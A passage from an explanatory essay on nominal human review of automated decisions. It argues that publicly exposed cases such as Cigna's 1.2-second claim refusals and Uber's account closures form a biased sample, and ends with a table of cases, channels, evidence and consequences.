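Findings that review is real are also rare. One is the Amsterdam court's decision on the fourth Uber driver, which concerned a single case. The ICO found that managers weigh successful candidates' answers, even where they ignore other candidates' answers. Outside automated decisions, covert tests at a European airport showed that officers caught 79% of real prohibited items, so they were looking at the screen. An insurer or a benefits office could commission a comparable test and publish a good result, which would be far stronger evidence than a policy promising human review.

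### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Known cases over-represent the most blatant forms of nominal review. A review time of 1.2 seconds is clearly too short for reading a medical file, even if the error rate is unknown. A reviewer who opens each file for two minutes and then always accepts the recommendation leaves records that look much more like those of a real review.

Exposed cases can give a misleading picture of nominal review. Suppose 1,000 organisations promise human review. In 100 of them, reviewers approve cases within seconds. In another 300, they open the file but never seriously consider disagreeing, and in the remaining 600 the review is real. If outsiders expose 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, they will find about five organisations from the first and one or two from the second. The first group, where the failure is most blatant, would make up roughly three-quarters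 of the exposures but only a quarter of the organisations with nominal review.

Exposure also depends on whether the people affected have help or expertise. The Uber drivers had a union and lawyers, and the French complainants had the support of a human rights group. Van Terheyden was a doctor who could recognise a poor medical argument. Someone who loses a small benefit or doesn't get a job interview rarely has these advantages, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

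Exposure also depends on what records the organisation keeps. Cigna was vulnerable to a leak because it counted its doctors' refusals every month. A company that kept no such figures would have had less to leak, even if its doctors refused claims just as quickly. This gives organisations an incentive to measure less, which a legal duty to keep the records would remove.

Real review produces no lawsuits and seldom a news story, so counting scandals can't establish what share of human review is nominal. The count would be the same if twice as many organisations offended but outsiders caught half as large a share of them. Only tests of randomly chosen organisations could provide an estimate.

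| Case | Channel | Decisive evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's bulk refusals | Leak to journalists | Refusals per doctor, and an average of 1.2 seconds each | Two class actions, both undecided in August 2026 |
| Uber's closure of drivers' accounts | Drivers' lawsuit | Uber couldn't show that employees had influenced three of the four decisions | Order to explain the decisions, then €584,000 in penalties |
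| Uber's automatic blocks | Complaint to a regulator | No person took part in the decisions | €825 million fine, under appeal |
| Ola's automated decisions | Drivers' lawsuit | The court found a decision fully automated | Order to explain its logic |
| British employers' rejections | Regulator's voluntary inquiry | Managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates | New guidance, but no announced fines |
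| Polish job centres | Official statistics, interviews and leaked documents | Advisers changed fewer than 1% of results from a badly built algorithm | Poland ended the profiling in 2019 |
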